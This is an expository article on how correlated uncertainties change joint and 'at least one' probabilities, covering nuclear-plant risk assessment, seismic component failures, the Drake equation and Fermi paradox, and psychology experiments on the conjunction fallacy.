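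The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells analysts to increase the number of runs until the standard error of the average is small or stops changing. The standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of runs. But the program estimates the standard deviation from the same runs, so the estimate can be too small if the rare high values have not come up yet. The NRC also recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which needs fewer draws because it spreads them evenly across each distribution.

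### When the correction matters

A sevenfold error in one cut set may have little effect on the total core-damage frequency. If cut sets with two correlated components make up a share f of the calculated total, correcting them raises it by a fraction f × (exp(s²) − 1). At an error factor of 10, the total rises by 6% if f is 1% and by 61% if f is 10%.

EPRI calculated how large the share can be before the total rises by more than 10%. The table lists EPRI's approximate limits next to the factors from the formula.

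| Error factor | Correction, two components | Largest share, two components | Correction, three components | Largest share, three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 18% | 3.8 times | 3% |
| 5 | 2.6 times | 8% | 18 times | 1% |
| 10 | 7.1 times | 2% | 360 times | much less than 1% |
| 30 | 72 times | much less than 1% | – | – |

The formula gives nearly the same limits, though at an error factor of 5 it allows a share of only 6% for two components.

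In several plant models that EPRI surveyed, the state-of-knowledge correlation raised the total core-damage frequency by less than 10%. One reason is that a shared rate causes no error in the mean unless it appears more than once in the same cut set. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, however the parts are correlated, so sharing a rate across 50 cut sets, once in each, doesn't change the mean total. It does make the total more uncertain, because all 50 are then too high or too low together. Better data also reduce the effect. If a plant keeps separate records for the valves in each system, an error in one set no longer affects all the valves.

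EPRI mentions one exception, the simultaneous rupture of several valves. Closed valves separate some low-pressure pipes from the reactor's high-pressure cooling system. If all the valves on such a pipe rupture, coolant can escape through it, possibly outside the containment building. The cut set for this event consists almost entirely of components of one type. Valve ruptures are also rare, so the data are likely to be sparse and the error factor large.

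EPRI warns that the correction can affect the calculated change in risk from a proposed plant modification much more than it affects the plant's total risk. A new maintenance schedule for the two valves in the example would alter only the cut sets that contain them. The calculated change in risk could then be wrong by the full factor of seven, even if the total were almost right.

### US requirements

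The NRC uses risk assessments when it decides whether to approve changes at a plant. It first issued its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* in March 2009 and last revised it in March 2017. The guidance refers to the 2009 edition of a standard by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. The standard has three capability categories, I to III, which require increasing detail, realism and plant-specific data.

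As EPRI quotes the standard, Category II requires analysts to estimate the mean core-damage frequency and account for the state-of-knowledge correlation "when significant". Category III requires them to calculate the mean by carrying the full distributions through the model, and to always include the correlation.

In its 2017 guidance, the NRC requires analysts in every category to check whether the correlation is important in the cut sets that matter most. These are the sets that together make up 95% of the core-damage frequency from a given type of hazard, or that contribute more than 1% each. If the correlation is unimportant there, a point estimate is enough for Category I. If it is important, even a Category I assessment must meet the Category II requirements, which means a simulation with shared sampling or something comparable. The NRC notes that checking whether the correlation is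 important can take as much work as including it.

Programs usually discard cut sets whose frequency is below some cutoff, to keep the calculation manageable. The guidance also warns that if a program multiplies the separate means at this stage, it may discard a cut set whose true frequency is several times higher than that product and above the cutoff. Shared sampling cannot restore the discarded cut set afterwards.

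### Common-cause failure

Two valves can also fail together because one physical event disables both, such as a flood in their room or a technician making the same mistake on each. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Knowing every failure rate exactly would eliminate the state-of-knowledge correlation but not common-cause failure.

A simple way to model common-cause failure in a pair of components is to assume that a fixed fraction of each one's failures comes from events that disable both. If each valve fails once in 1,000 times and 5% of those failures come from shared events, both valves fail together about 50 times in a million. The figure is 1 in a million if the valves fail independently, and 7.1 in a million if they share an uncertain failure rate with an error factor of 10. EPRI also finds that common-cause failure tends to add more to the mean risk than the state-of-knowledge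 correlation does.

The NRC says that a PRA should include both, because accounting for one does not account for the other. The two may also apply to different groups of components. For example, analysts might consider common-cause failure among the pumps of a single system but use one failure rate for every pump of that type in the plant.

### Earthquakes: complete, partial or no dependence

An earthquake is a common cause of failure because it shakes the whole plant at once. Analysts estimate the probability that each component fails at a given strength of shaking, then average over the earthquakes that might strike the site. They also have to decide how the failures of different components are related at a given strength of shaking. According to *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)* (Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues, 2017), analysts usually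 assume that identical components next to each other all fail if one fails, and that other components fail independently.

For partial dependence, they recommend dividing the uncertainty about each component's strength into a part shared with other components and a part of its own. The analyst fixes the shared part at some value, multiplies the components' failure probabilities at that value, and averages the results over all the values the shared part might take. The principle is the same as drawing a shared failure rate once per run.

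The table gives their results for three components, in failures per million years. In the first four rows all three must fail, and in the last row at least one must.

| Case | No dependence | Partial dependence | Complete dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail: identical, side by side | 1.02 | 1.15 | 4.16 |
| All fail: identical, on different floors | 0.61 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| All fail: different types, side by side | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
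| All fail: different types, on different floors | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| At least one fails | 7.79 | 6.49 | 4.34 |

Complete dependence roughly doubles or quadruples the frequency of all three failing, but cuts the frequency of at least one failure by 44%. The results for partial dependence fall in between, except in the fourth row, where the figure is slightly low. Budnitz and colleagues attribute this to their numerical method.

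Even the column for no dependence includes the effect of a shared earthquake. Under complete dependence, three identical components side by side are no safer than one, so the figure for that case, 4.16 failures per million years, is also the rate for a single component. Adding two more components with no dependence beyond the shared earthquake reduces the rate only to 1.02, whereas adding a second valve in the pipe-break example reduced the frequency a thousandfold. Most of the difference comes from violent earthquakes. If the shaking is strong enough to give each component a 90% chance of failing, all three fail 73% of the time even when they fail independently.

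Dependence therefore matters most in moderate earthquakes. The experts whom Budnitz and colleagues consulted placed the greatest sensitivity at levels of shaking where a component has a chance of failing between about 5% and 25% or 35%. One of the report's examples, which Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026), in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, use to test their software, has two identical water tanks. Each has an even chance of surviving a ground acceleration of 0.7 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The shared part makes up about 35% of the variance in the logarithm of each tank's strength. At 0.44 g, each tank has a 10% chance of failing, and the method gives these results:

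| Dependence | Both tanks fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 19% |
| Partial | 2.4% | 17.6% |
| Complete | 10% | 10% |

Complete dependence is a cautious assumption only if one tank is enough for the plant. The danger is then that both tanks fail, and the assumption overstates that risk. If the plant needs both tanks, the danger is that at least one fails, and the assumption understates that risk.

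Korlapati and colleagues found the second error in a study of a full-scale nuclear plant. Analysts had grouped similar components and given each group the strength of its weakest member. In one group of two motor control centres, which are cabinets that supply and control electric motors, the weaker had an even chance of surviving 1.22 g. After allowing for partial dependence between the two, the chance that both survived was even at only 1.13 g. For the supports of a steam generator, whose two weakest parts had strengths of 1.35 g and 1.36 g, the combined figure was 1.23 g. The correction is small when one component is much weaker than the rest, because the group's survival then depends mostly on that component.

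The method's weak point is choosing the size of the shared part. Budnitz and colleagues found no rules or empirical data for setting it, so analysts must judge it from how similar the components and their surroundings are. Past earthquakes provide few observations at the most important levels of shaking, and laboratories often tested only a single item or stopped before it failed.

Soga, Higo and Miura (2022) show in *Theoretical comparison of models for a seismically induced joint failure probability* that dividing strength into shared and separate parts also rules out negative correlations, because the shared part always pushes the components in the same direction. They recommend an older model, from a US research programme on earthquake safety, because it allows any correlation between −1 and 1 and computers can evaluate it efficiently.

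## The Drake equation: searching many stars with uncertain odds

Reactor engineers can estimate failure rates from the records of many valves, but astronomers who ask whether the galaxy holds other civilizations know of only one inhabited planet. They also have to answer two kinds of question. Whether a given star has everything a civilization needs is an "all of these" question, and whether any star in the galaxy does is an "at least one of these" question.

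In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed a formula for N, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L.

The last column of the table gives the ranges that Sandberg and colleagues consider roughly consistent with current knowledge.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | new stars per year | 1 to 100 |
| fp | share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
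| ne | habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | share of habitable planets where life starts | almost 0 to 1 |
| fi | share of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The first six factors give the number of new detectable civilizations per year. Multiplying by L gives the number that exist at any one time, just as a hotel that admits ten guests a day for three nights each has 30 guests.

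Most authors use one best guess for each factor. The published results range from 0.0003 to 100 million civilizations, and 64% of them are above 100. If the expected number were 100, an empty galaxy would be practically impossible, yet nobody has found any sign of another civilization. This conflict is known as the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was.

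### Nine factors and 100 billion stars

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the point estimates create the paradox, and they illustrate this with an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 0.2, and the nine uncertainties are independent.

The point estimate for each factor is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion and the expected number of inhabited stars is 100. The chance that all 100 billion stars are empty is then

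(1 − 0.000000001)^100,000,000,000 ≈ e^−100 ≈ 3.7 × 10^−44.

Sandberg and colleagues then drew all nine factors at random, many times over. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of cases.

The factors are independent, so multiplying their means causes no error, and the expected number of inhabited stars is 100 in both calculations. The error comes from treating the stars as independent in the search step, when they all share the same nine unknown factors, like oil wells in the same basin. If each star had its own independent set of factors, 3.7 × 10^−44 would be correct.

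The expected number of inhabited stars could be as high as 51,200, if all nine factors were 0.2. It has about a 2% chance of exceeding 1,000, but those cases contribute 39% of the mean. It also has a 25% chance of being below one, and its median is only about 9. Using the median as the point estimate for the search would not work either, because it gives only a 0.015% chance of an empty galaxy.

### Two estimates for the real galaxy

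For the Milky Way, Sandberg and colleagues first used other people's guesses. They collected the published estimates of each factor, drew one at random for each of the seven, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting values of N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and 30% were below one. Sandberg and colleagues treat that share as the probability that we are alone in the galaxy. (Strictly, the chance of an empty galaxy is the mean of e^−N, but the two differ by only about one percentage point.)

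This method mixes one author's pessimism about life with another's optimism about intelligence, so it produces values both lower and higher than any single author gave. It measures the spread of opinion, which may be narrower than the real uncertainty. Its results also depend on a few very low estimates. When Sandberg and colleagues tested how much the result depended on which estimates were in the collection, the 30% figure ranged from 27% to 52%.

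Their second analysis used the ranges in the table. For every factor except fl, they treated each order of magnitude in the range as equally likely, so L is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 years as between one billion and ten billion. The probability that N is below one rose to 52%. N had a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32.

The mean and median of N can differ this much because N spans so many orders of magnitude. L exceeds a billion years in only one case in eight, but those cases contribute 90% of its mean. The mean of N depends on the few combinations in which nearly every factor is high.

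Multiplying the means of the seven factors gives 28 million civilizations, close to the simulated mean. But a forecaster who treated this estimate as the known number would conclude that the galaxy could not be empty.

### The origin of life

Most of the 52% comes from fl, the fraction of habitable planets where life starts. If life started on all of them, the other six ranges would leave only about a 10% chance that N is below one. Conversely, when Sandberg and colleagues set every factor except fl to the most optimistic published value, they still got a 41% chance.

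"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" models the start of life as a chemical event that occurs at some rate per unit of volume and time. If the expected number of these events on a planet is r, the chance of at least one is fl = 1 − e^−r. The paper gives r a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This spread is so wide that fl has only about a 2% chance of lying between 1% and 99%.

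The argument for such a wide spread is that life may have required a long molecule to assemble by chance. RNA, which probably carried genetic information before DNA did, has four kinds of building block. The chance of getting one particular sequence of 50 blocks is about 1 in 10^30, and for 200 blocks it is about 1 in 10^120. Not knowing whether life needed 50 or 200 therefore adds 90 orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

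Chemistry may have had shortcuts, however. Folding a protein into its working shape by random search would take far longer than the age of the universe, but real proteins fold quickly. Sandberg and colleagues reply that evolution produced that shortcut, and that a similar one before life existed would need a speculative mechanism. They don't rule it out, and their range implies about an even chance that life starts almost everywhere.

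Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) quotes an argument by the astronomers Kipping and Lewis that independently supports a distribution with two peaks. They compare planets to beakers of water. If someone drops an unknown substance into many beakers under nearly the same conditions, it will probably dissolve in almost all of them or almost none. Life on similar planets should likewise start nearly always or hardly ever. But the argument doesn't establish how likely each peak is, and those probabilities largely determine the chance of an empty galaxy. That chance is roughly the probability of the low peak plus a tenth of the probability of the high one.

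Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, rebuilt the model and varied this factor:

| Assumption about fl | Median of N | Chance that N is below one |
|---|---|---|
| Wide spread around a median rate of one per planet | 1.8 | 48% |
| Separate ranges for time, volume and reaction rate | about 10^−66 | 84% |
| Exactly 16% | 500 | 17% |
| Probably below 25%, with a mean of 9% | 170 | 23% |

In the second row, fl is close to 1 with 16% probability and close to 0 otherwise, so its mean is about 16%. Replacing that distribution with its mean, as in the third row, lowers the chance of being alone from 84% to 17%. The mean N is about 9 million in both rows.

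Lumina calls the original spread implausibly large but considers the main conclusion robust, because even 17% is a substantial chance. The conclusion is robust for the galaxy but not for the observable universe, where Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone at 38%. If fl had the same range as fi, 0.001 to 1, the lowest possible N for our galaxy would be one 100-millionth. The observable universe has tens of billions of times as many stars as the galaxy, so even at that N it would contain hundreds of civilizations on average.

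Lumina could not explain why it got 48% instead of 52%. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, also got 48%, and 26% instead of 38% for the observable universe. The results probably differ because of the units. Lumina's version has a standard deviation of 50 in the natural logarithm, which is about 22 orders of magnitude. That spread gives 48% and 26%, while a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude gives 52% and 39%.

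### Silence, and factors that go together

Sandberg and colleagues then update the 52% to account for our failure to find anyone. They use Bayes' rule, which shifts probability away from values of N that make this failure unlikely. Finding nothing around 1,000 stars raises the 52% only to 53%, and assuming that there is no civilization within about 60 light years raises it to 57%. The figure reaches 99.6% if one assumes that civilizations tend to settle the galaxy and would have reached our neighbourhood by now. That assumption is very uncertain, and Lumina could not reproduce the 99.6%.

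Radio silence is weak evidence that we are alone, because other civilizations could be out of range or have existed at the wrong time. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) estimate the chance that a signal from within 500 light years would have reached us during the 65 years or so in which we could have received it. They ran their model with 100,000 random combinations of assumptions, and the median chance was below 42%. The median was below 6% if planets usually need as long as Earth did, about 4.5 billion years, to produce a technological civilization. The overall probability of contact is the mean over all the combinations, which could be a good deal higher than these medians.

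All these models treat the factors as independent. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, suggest that the universe may be generally friendly or hostile to complexity, which would make the factors high or low together. They consider three chances: that life starts on a planet, that it reaches our level, and that it then becomes visible across the universe. We see no other civilizations, which implies that the product of the three is tiny. If the chances are independent, finding microbes on another planet would be bad news for us, because it would suggest that life starts easily and that a later step is harder than we thought, possibly the one still ahead of us. But when Verendel and Häggström make the three chances always equal, the same discovery raises the estimates of all three and is good news. They find perfect correlation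 too extreme, and use it to show that the conclusion depends on the assumption of independence.

Sandberg and colleagues reply that they tested two sources of correlation (life spreading between planets and radiation bursts that sterilise whole regions) and found modest effects. Verendel and Häggström had in mind a different source, how favourable conditions are to complexity in general.

Correlation between factors can raise or lower the chance of an empty galaxy. If the nine factors in the invented galaxy were always equal, high values would coincide, and the expected number of inhabited stars would rise from 100 to 5,120. Low values would also coincide, so the chance of an empty galaxy would rise from 21% to 28%. Suppose instead that the origin of life and the origin of intelligence are each either nearly certain or nearly impossible, with equal chances. If the two are independent, there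 is a 75% chance that at least one is nearly impossible and the galaxy is empty. If they always go together, the chance falls to 50%.

### Whether our own existence is evidence

Life started on Earth, but it is disputed whether this is evidence about life on other planets. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that it is not, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where life started. The observation therefore has a probability of 1 whether life is common or extremely rare, so it cannot support either hypothesis over the other.

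Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, defends his earlier objection that Carter calculates the probability after the fact. If a coin has landed heads ten times, that result is now certain, but it is still evidence about whether the coin is fair. One should use the probability before the tosses, which is 1 in 1,024 for a fair coin. Similarly, one should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began.

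Baak and Snoek apply this to the Drake equation. If the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−n, which falls below 5% when n is below 0.051. They exclude those values of n because humanity's existence would be too improbable. The share of the remaining cases in which we are alone in the observable universe drops from 26% to 2.4%. The share in which we are alone in the galaxy drops only from 48% to 32%, since the universe can contain a civilization even if there are very few per galaxy. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that their premise is controversial.

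They also calculate that if n is exactly one, the chance of a second civilization, given at least one, is 42%, the same as for a second matching couple in *People v. Collins*. As in that case, the chance rises to 63% given that a particular one, our planet, has a civilization.

When life began may be better evidence than the fact that it did. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allows for the selection effect that worried Carter. Suppose life and intelligence are both very unlikely to arise in the 5.3 billion years for which Earth can support life. On the rare planets where both do arise, life tends to start fairly early, because intelligence needs time to follow. But the chance that it starts in the first 0.2 billion years is only about 2 × 0.2/5.3, or 1 in 13. A recent study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2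 billion years ago, about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. If life starts quickly wherever it can, we would expect a date this early, so the evidence favours a quick start by at least 13 to 1.

Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability that life hardly ever starts to 1 in 14, and the chance of an empty galaxy to about 16%. Someone who began with Lumina's 84% for the low peak would end with about a 36% chance of an empty galaxy. Kipping notes that the new date may not survive scrutiny, and that Earth-like conditions may themselves be rare. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) judges that his joint analysis of life and intelligence narrows the uncertainty without removing it.

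### Hard steps after the origin of life

Intelligence may be rare even if life is common. Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. He saw no reason why the evolution of intelligence should take about as long as a star burns. If it usually took much less time, we should have appeared earlier. He concluded that it usually takes far longer, and that we are on one of the few planets where it finished in time. The delay would come from a few "hard steps", each of which takes much longer on average than the time available.

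If n hard steps must happen one after another, the chance that all are complete by time t is proportional to t^n. On planets where they are completed in time, the last step comes on average after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the available period. Our arrival halfway through that period would fit one step. But in more recent models, Earth becomes uninhabitable in 1 to 1.9 billion years. That would put our arrival 70% to 80% of the way through, which fits two to five steps.

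Multiplying the chances of hard steps gives too high a figure. Suppose there are five steps, and each would have a 1% chance if it had the whole period to itself. The product is 1 in 10 billion. But the steps must share the period, so a late first step leaves less time for the rest. The correct chance is 120 times lower, about 1 in 1.2 trillion.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, as Carter's model predicts.

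Mills and colleagues point out that an event can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first lineage to succeed may also have occupied the available habitats, or changed the environment so that no other lineage could repeat the step. Photosynthesis, for instance, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Mills and colleagues also suggest that we arrived late because each step became possible only when the environment had changed enough. They describe this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses both models and considers whether the genetic code and language were bottlenecks.

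Kipping's evidence on intelligence is much weaker than his evidence on life. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2020) reports that in his 2020 analysis he found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely emerges.

The chance of an empty galaxy depends heavily on how this dispute is resolved. Suppose Kipping is right that there is only a 1 in 14 chance that life hardly ever starts. If intelligence nearly always follows life, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 8%. If there is an even chance that intelligence hardly ever follows, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 54%, slightly more than Sandberg and colleagues' original figure.

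## Experiments on how people judge joint events

People often estimate the probability of a whole outcome, such as a building project finishing on time, without multiplying the probabilities of its parts. Psychologists have compared such estimates with the laws of probability for decades. They have found that people tend to overestimate the probability of joint events and underestimate the probability of "at least one" events, which is the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy.

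### Bar-Hillel's bets

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel tested this in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) by letting people choose between gambles. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe the gambles in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In each one, the player drew from a bag of red and white marbles and put every marble back before the next draw.

| To win, the player must draw | Red marbles in the bag | Chance of winning |
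|---|---|---|
| red on a single draw | 50% | 50% |
| red seven times in a row | 90% | 47.8% |
| red at least once in seven draws | 10% | 52.2% |

A significant majority preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw. Most people also preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven, so the majority chose the bet less likely to win both times. A preference for bets with more draws might explain the first choice but not the second. The chances of winning differ by only about two percentage points in each comparison, so the experiment shows the direction of the error but not its size.

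Tversky and Kahneman explain the choices by anchoring, which means starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. Someone estimating the chance of seven reds in a row starts from 90% and doesn't come down far enough. Someone estimating the chance of at least one red in seven draws starts from 10% and doesn't go up far enough.

They showed the effect of starting points in other tasks. In one, a wheel of fortune produced a number, and people then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% for those who saw it stop at 65. In another task, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence began 1 × 2 × 3 and 2,250 when it began 8 × 7 × 6. The correct answer is 40,320.

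If anchoring works the same way outside the laboratory, people will be too confident about plans, which succeed only if every step does. They will also underestimate the risk of failure in a complex system such as a nuclear reactor, where any one of many faults can cause trouble.

### The conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people respect the rule that a joint event can be no more probable than its least probable part. They call it the conjunction fallacy when someone directly compares a joint event with one of its parts and judges the joint event more probable.

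Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", as did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science.

Tversky and Kahneman then tried simpler wordings, other subjects and other participants:

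| Problem | Participants | Share who favoured the joint event |
|---|---|---|
| Linda, with only the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Linda, comparing "feminist bank teller" with "bank teller whether or not she is a feminist" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Linda, as a choice between $10 bets | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Linda, rated on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students who had taken statistics | 36% |
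| Tennis player Björn Borg loses the first set but wins the match, or just loses the first set | 93 members of the public | 72% |
| A patient has a typical and an unusual symptom, or just the unusual one | 103 doctors | 91% on average |

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the Linda result to representativeness, meaning that people judge how well a description fits their picture of a person, and calling Linda a feminist improves the fit. When the problem described Linda only as "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the joint event as less likely than either of its parts.

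Some critics suspect instead that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their ranking could be correct. But a similar misunderstanding doesn't explain the doctors' answers, because 60 of the 62 who answered a follow-up question had understood that the patient could have other symptoms besides the one listed.

One experiment used a dice game that did not mention the word "probability". Players chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green and two red faces. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can never appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of the 125 people who played for real money chose the longer one.

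### Experts' political forecasts

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers.)

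The true inconsistency is probably larger than the ratio of 3.4 between these figures. If only half of all possible suspensions would have followed an invasion of Poland, the estimate for the joint event should have been half of 0.14%, or 0.07%. The forecasters' estimate was almost seven times as high.

A second pair of questions was about a 30% fall in American oil consumption. Forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to the fall alone and 0.36% to the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

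These results do not show which of the two estimates was wrong. The forecasters with the longer question may have guessed too high because they found the story convincing, or those with the shorter one may have guessed too low because they did not think of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both possibilities. They also point out that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages do not measure how common such errors are in general.

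### Joint estimates compared with their parts

An estimate can be within the upper limit and still be much too high. If a doctor gives each of two steps a 70% chance and both together 69%, the joint estimate is below the 70% limit, but the product is 49%.

In *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022) compared 215 doctors' joint estimates with the products of their own estimates for the steps. Obstetricians read about a baby lying brow first during labour. They estimated the chance of a vaginal delivery, the chance that the baby would turn into a position that allowed one, and the chance of a vaginal delivery from that position. Lung specialists estimated the chance that a biopsy of a small growth would reveal cancer, the chance that the growth was cancerous, and the chance that a biopsy would detect cancer if it was there.

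Among the lung specialists, 87% gave a joint estimate at least as high as one of its parts, and the average joint estimate was 19.8 percentage points above the product. For the obstetricians, the figures were 75% and 12.8 points. Only one of the 215 doctors gave exactly the product.

Arkes and colleagues describe the steps as independent, but their comparison does not require independence. The doctors were asked how likely each second step was if the first had happened, so the chain rule applies. One could object to the obstetric result because a baby can sometimes be born vaginally from a different position, and a doctor who allowed for this could rightly give an estimate above the product. This objection does not apply to the lung specialists, whose estimates exceeded the product by more.

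An early study by Wyer tested events that are not steps in a sequence. People estimated the chance that someone had one attribute, the chance that they had another, and the chance that they had both. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports that the joint estimates rose and fell closely with the product of the two separate estimates but were consistently higher. Positive correlation between the attributes could justify some of that gap.

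Nilsson and colleagues removed this problem by using boxes of marbles with known contents. Their 29 students watched draws from five boxes and then estimated the chance of drawing a particular marble from one box, or a particular marble from each of two boxes. The draws were independent, so the correct joint estimate was the product of the two chances. Estimates for single boxes were too high by 3 or 4 points on average, and joint estimates by 17 or 18. Multiplying the students' estimates for the single boxes would have given an average error of about 4 points, so most of the error in the joint estimates arose when they combined the two chances. More practice made the joint estimates follow the true values more closely but did not reduce the average error.

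Nilsson and colleagues found that most students' answers fitted a weighted average better than a product. Their model gives the lower probability a weight of 80% and the higher one 20%. For chances of 50% and 80%, it predicts an answer of 56%, while the correct answer is 40%. A weighted average is never below the lower chance, so someone who follows this rule commits the conjunction fallacy whenever the two chances differ.

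Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, propose an even simpler rule. They argue that most people start from the less likely event when judging the chance that both happen, and from the more likely event when judging the chance that either happens, then adjust up or down more or less at random. In their study of 80 students and university staff, only the less likely event helped predict estimates for both, and only the more likely event helped predict estimates for either.

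The experiments tested only pairs of events. If people judge longer plans the same way, they would give a plan with six independent steps, each 80% likely to succeed, about an 80% chance of success, when the correct figure is 26%.

### Random noise as an explanation

The computer scientist Fintan Costello and the physicist Paul Watts reject the idea that people use faulty rules. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people reason correctly about probability but with random errors of memory. In their model, someone estimates the probability of an event by recalling past episodes and counting those in which it occurred. Each episode has a small chance d of being misremembered, in either direction. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

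(1 − 2d) × P + d.

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. With d at 10%, an event with a true probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, and one with a true probability of 95% gets 86%. Joint events are often improbable, so people overestimate them, while "at least one" events are often probable, so people underestimate them. Unlike anchoring on the parts, this model implies that people will underestimate a joint event if its probability is above 50%.

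The model also explains the conjunction fallacy. The average estimate for a joint event is never above the average for one of its parts, but individual estimates vary, so the estimate for the joint event is sometimes higher. This should occur most often when the true probability of the joint event is close to that of one part, as it is when that part is rare and nearly always comes with the other. Costello and Watts cite several studies that found this pattern.

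A question Tversky and Kahneman asked students fits the pattern too. They asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the joint event. That share fell to 29% when the joint event combined one man's heart attack with another man's age. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the fall to the missing causal link between age and heart attacks. But removing the link also makes the joint event less probable, so the noise model predicts a fall as well.

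Costello and Watts make a more distinctive prediction about four estimates taken together. For any events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Suppose the true values are 70%, 40%, 30% and 80%. With d at 10%, the average estimates are 66%, 42%, 34% and 74%. Each estimate is wrong, but the errors cancel, so the sum is still zero. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that when they combined people's estimates in ways that should cancel the noise, the results were very close to what probability theory requires. If people used unrelated rules of thumb for "and" and "or", we would have no reason to expect their errors to cancel.

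Fisk and colleagues found less agreement with the same equation, which implies that the gap between the estimates for the less likely event and for "both" should equal the gap between the estimates for "either" and for the more likely event. The two gaps differed significantly in two of their five scenarios, and people with a large first gap did not tend to have a large second one. But the participants gave their "either" estimates after another task, which may have affected the comparison.

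Nilsson and colleagues tested whether random variation in people's answers contributes to the fallacy by asking each question twice. If it does, people whose answers varied more should have committed the fallacy more often, but there was practically no correlation. With fewer than 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

In the simplest version of the noise model, people should commit the fallacy in no more than half of their answers if their memory for joint events is as reliable as their memory for the parts. Costello and Watts argue that the much higher rates in the Linda problem come from its wording, and that better-controlled studies usually find rates of 50% or less.

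Two of the earlier results are harder to explain by noise. The forecasters in Istanbul gave the joint event a higher average probability than the single event, which cannot happen in this version of the model. Greater noise for joint events could produce this, but then the errors in the four estimates would not generally cancel. In Bar-Hillel's experiment, noise could pull an estimate of 48% towards 50% but not past it, so it doesn't explain why a majority preferred to bet on seven reds in a row. However, the model describes estimates from memory, and people may judge a bet with stated odds differently.

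### Whether splitting the question helps

Tversky and Kahneman found that first asking people about one part of a joint event can prevent many conjunction fallacies. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher answer to the second question. This fell to 31% when the researchers first asked what percentage of the men were over 55. Asking for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages reduced it to 25%, and doing both reduced it to 11%.

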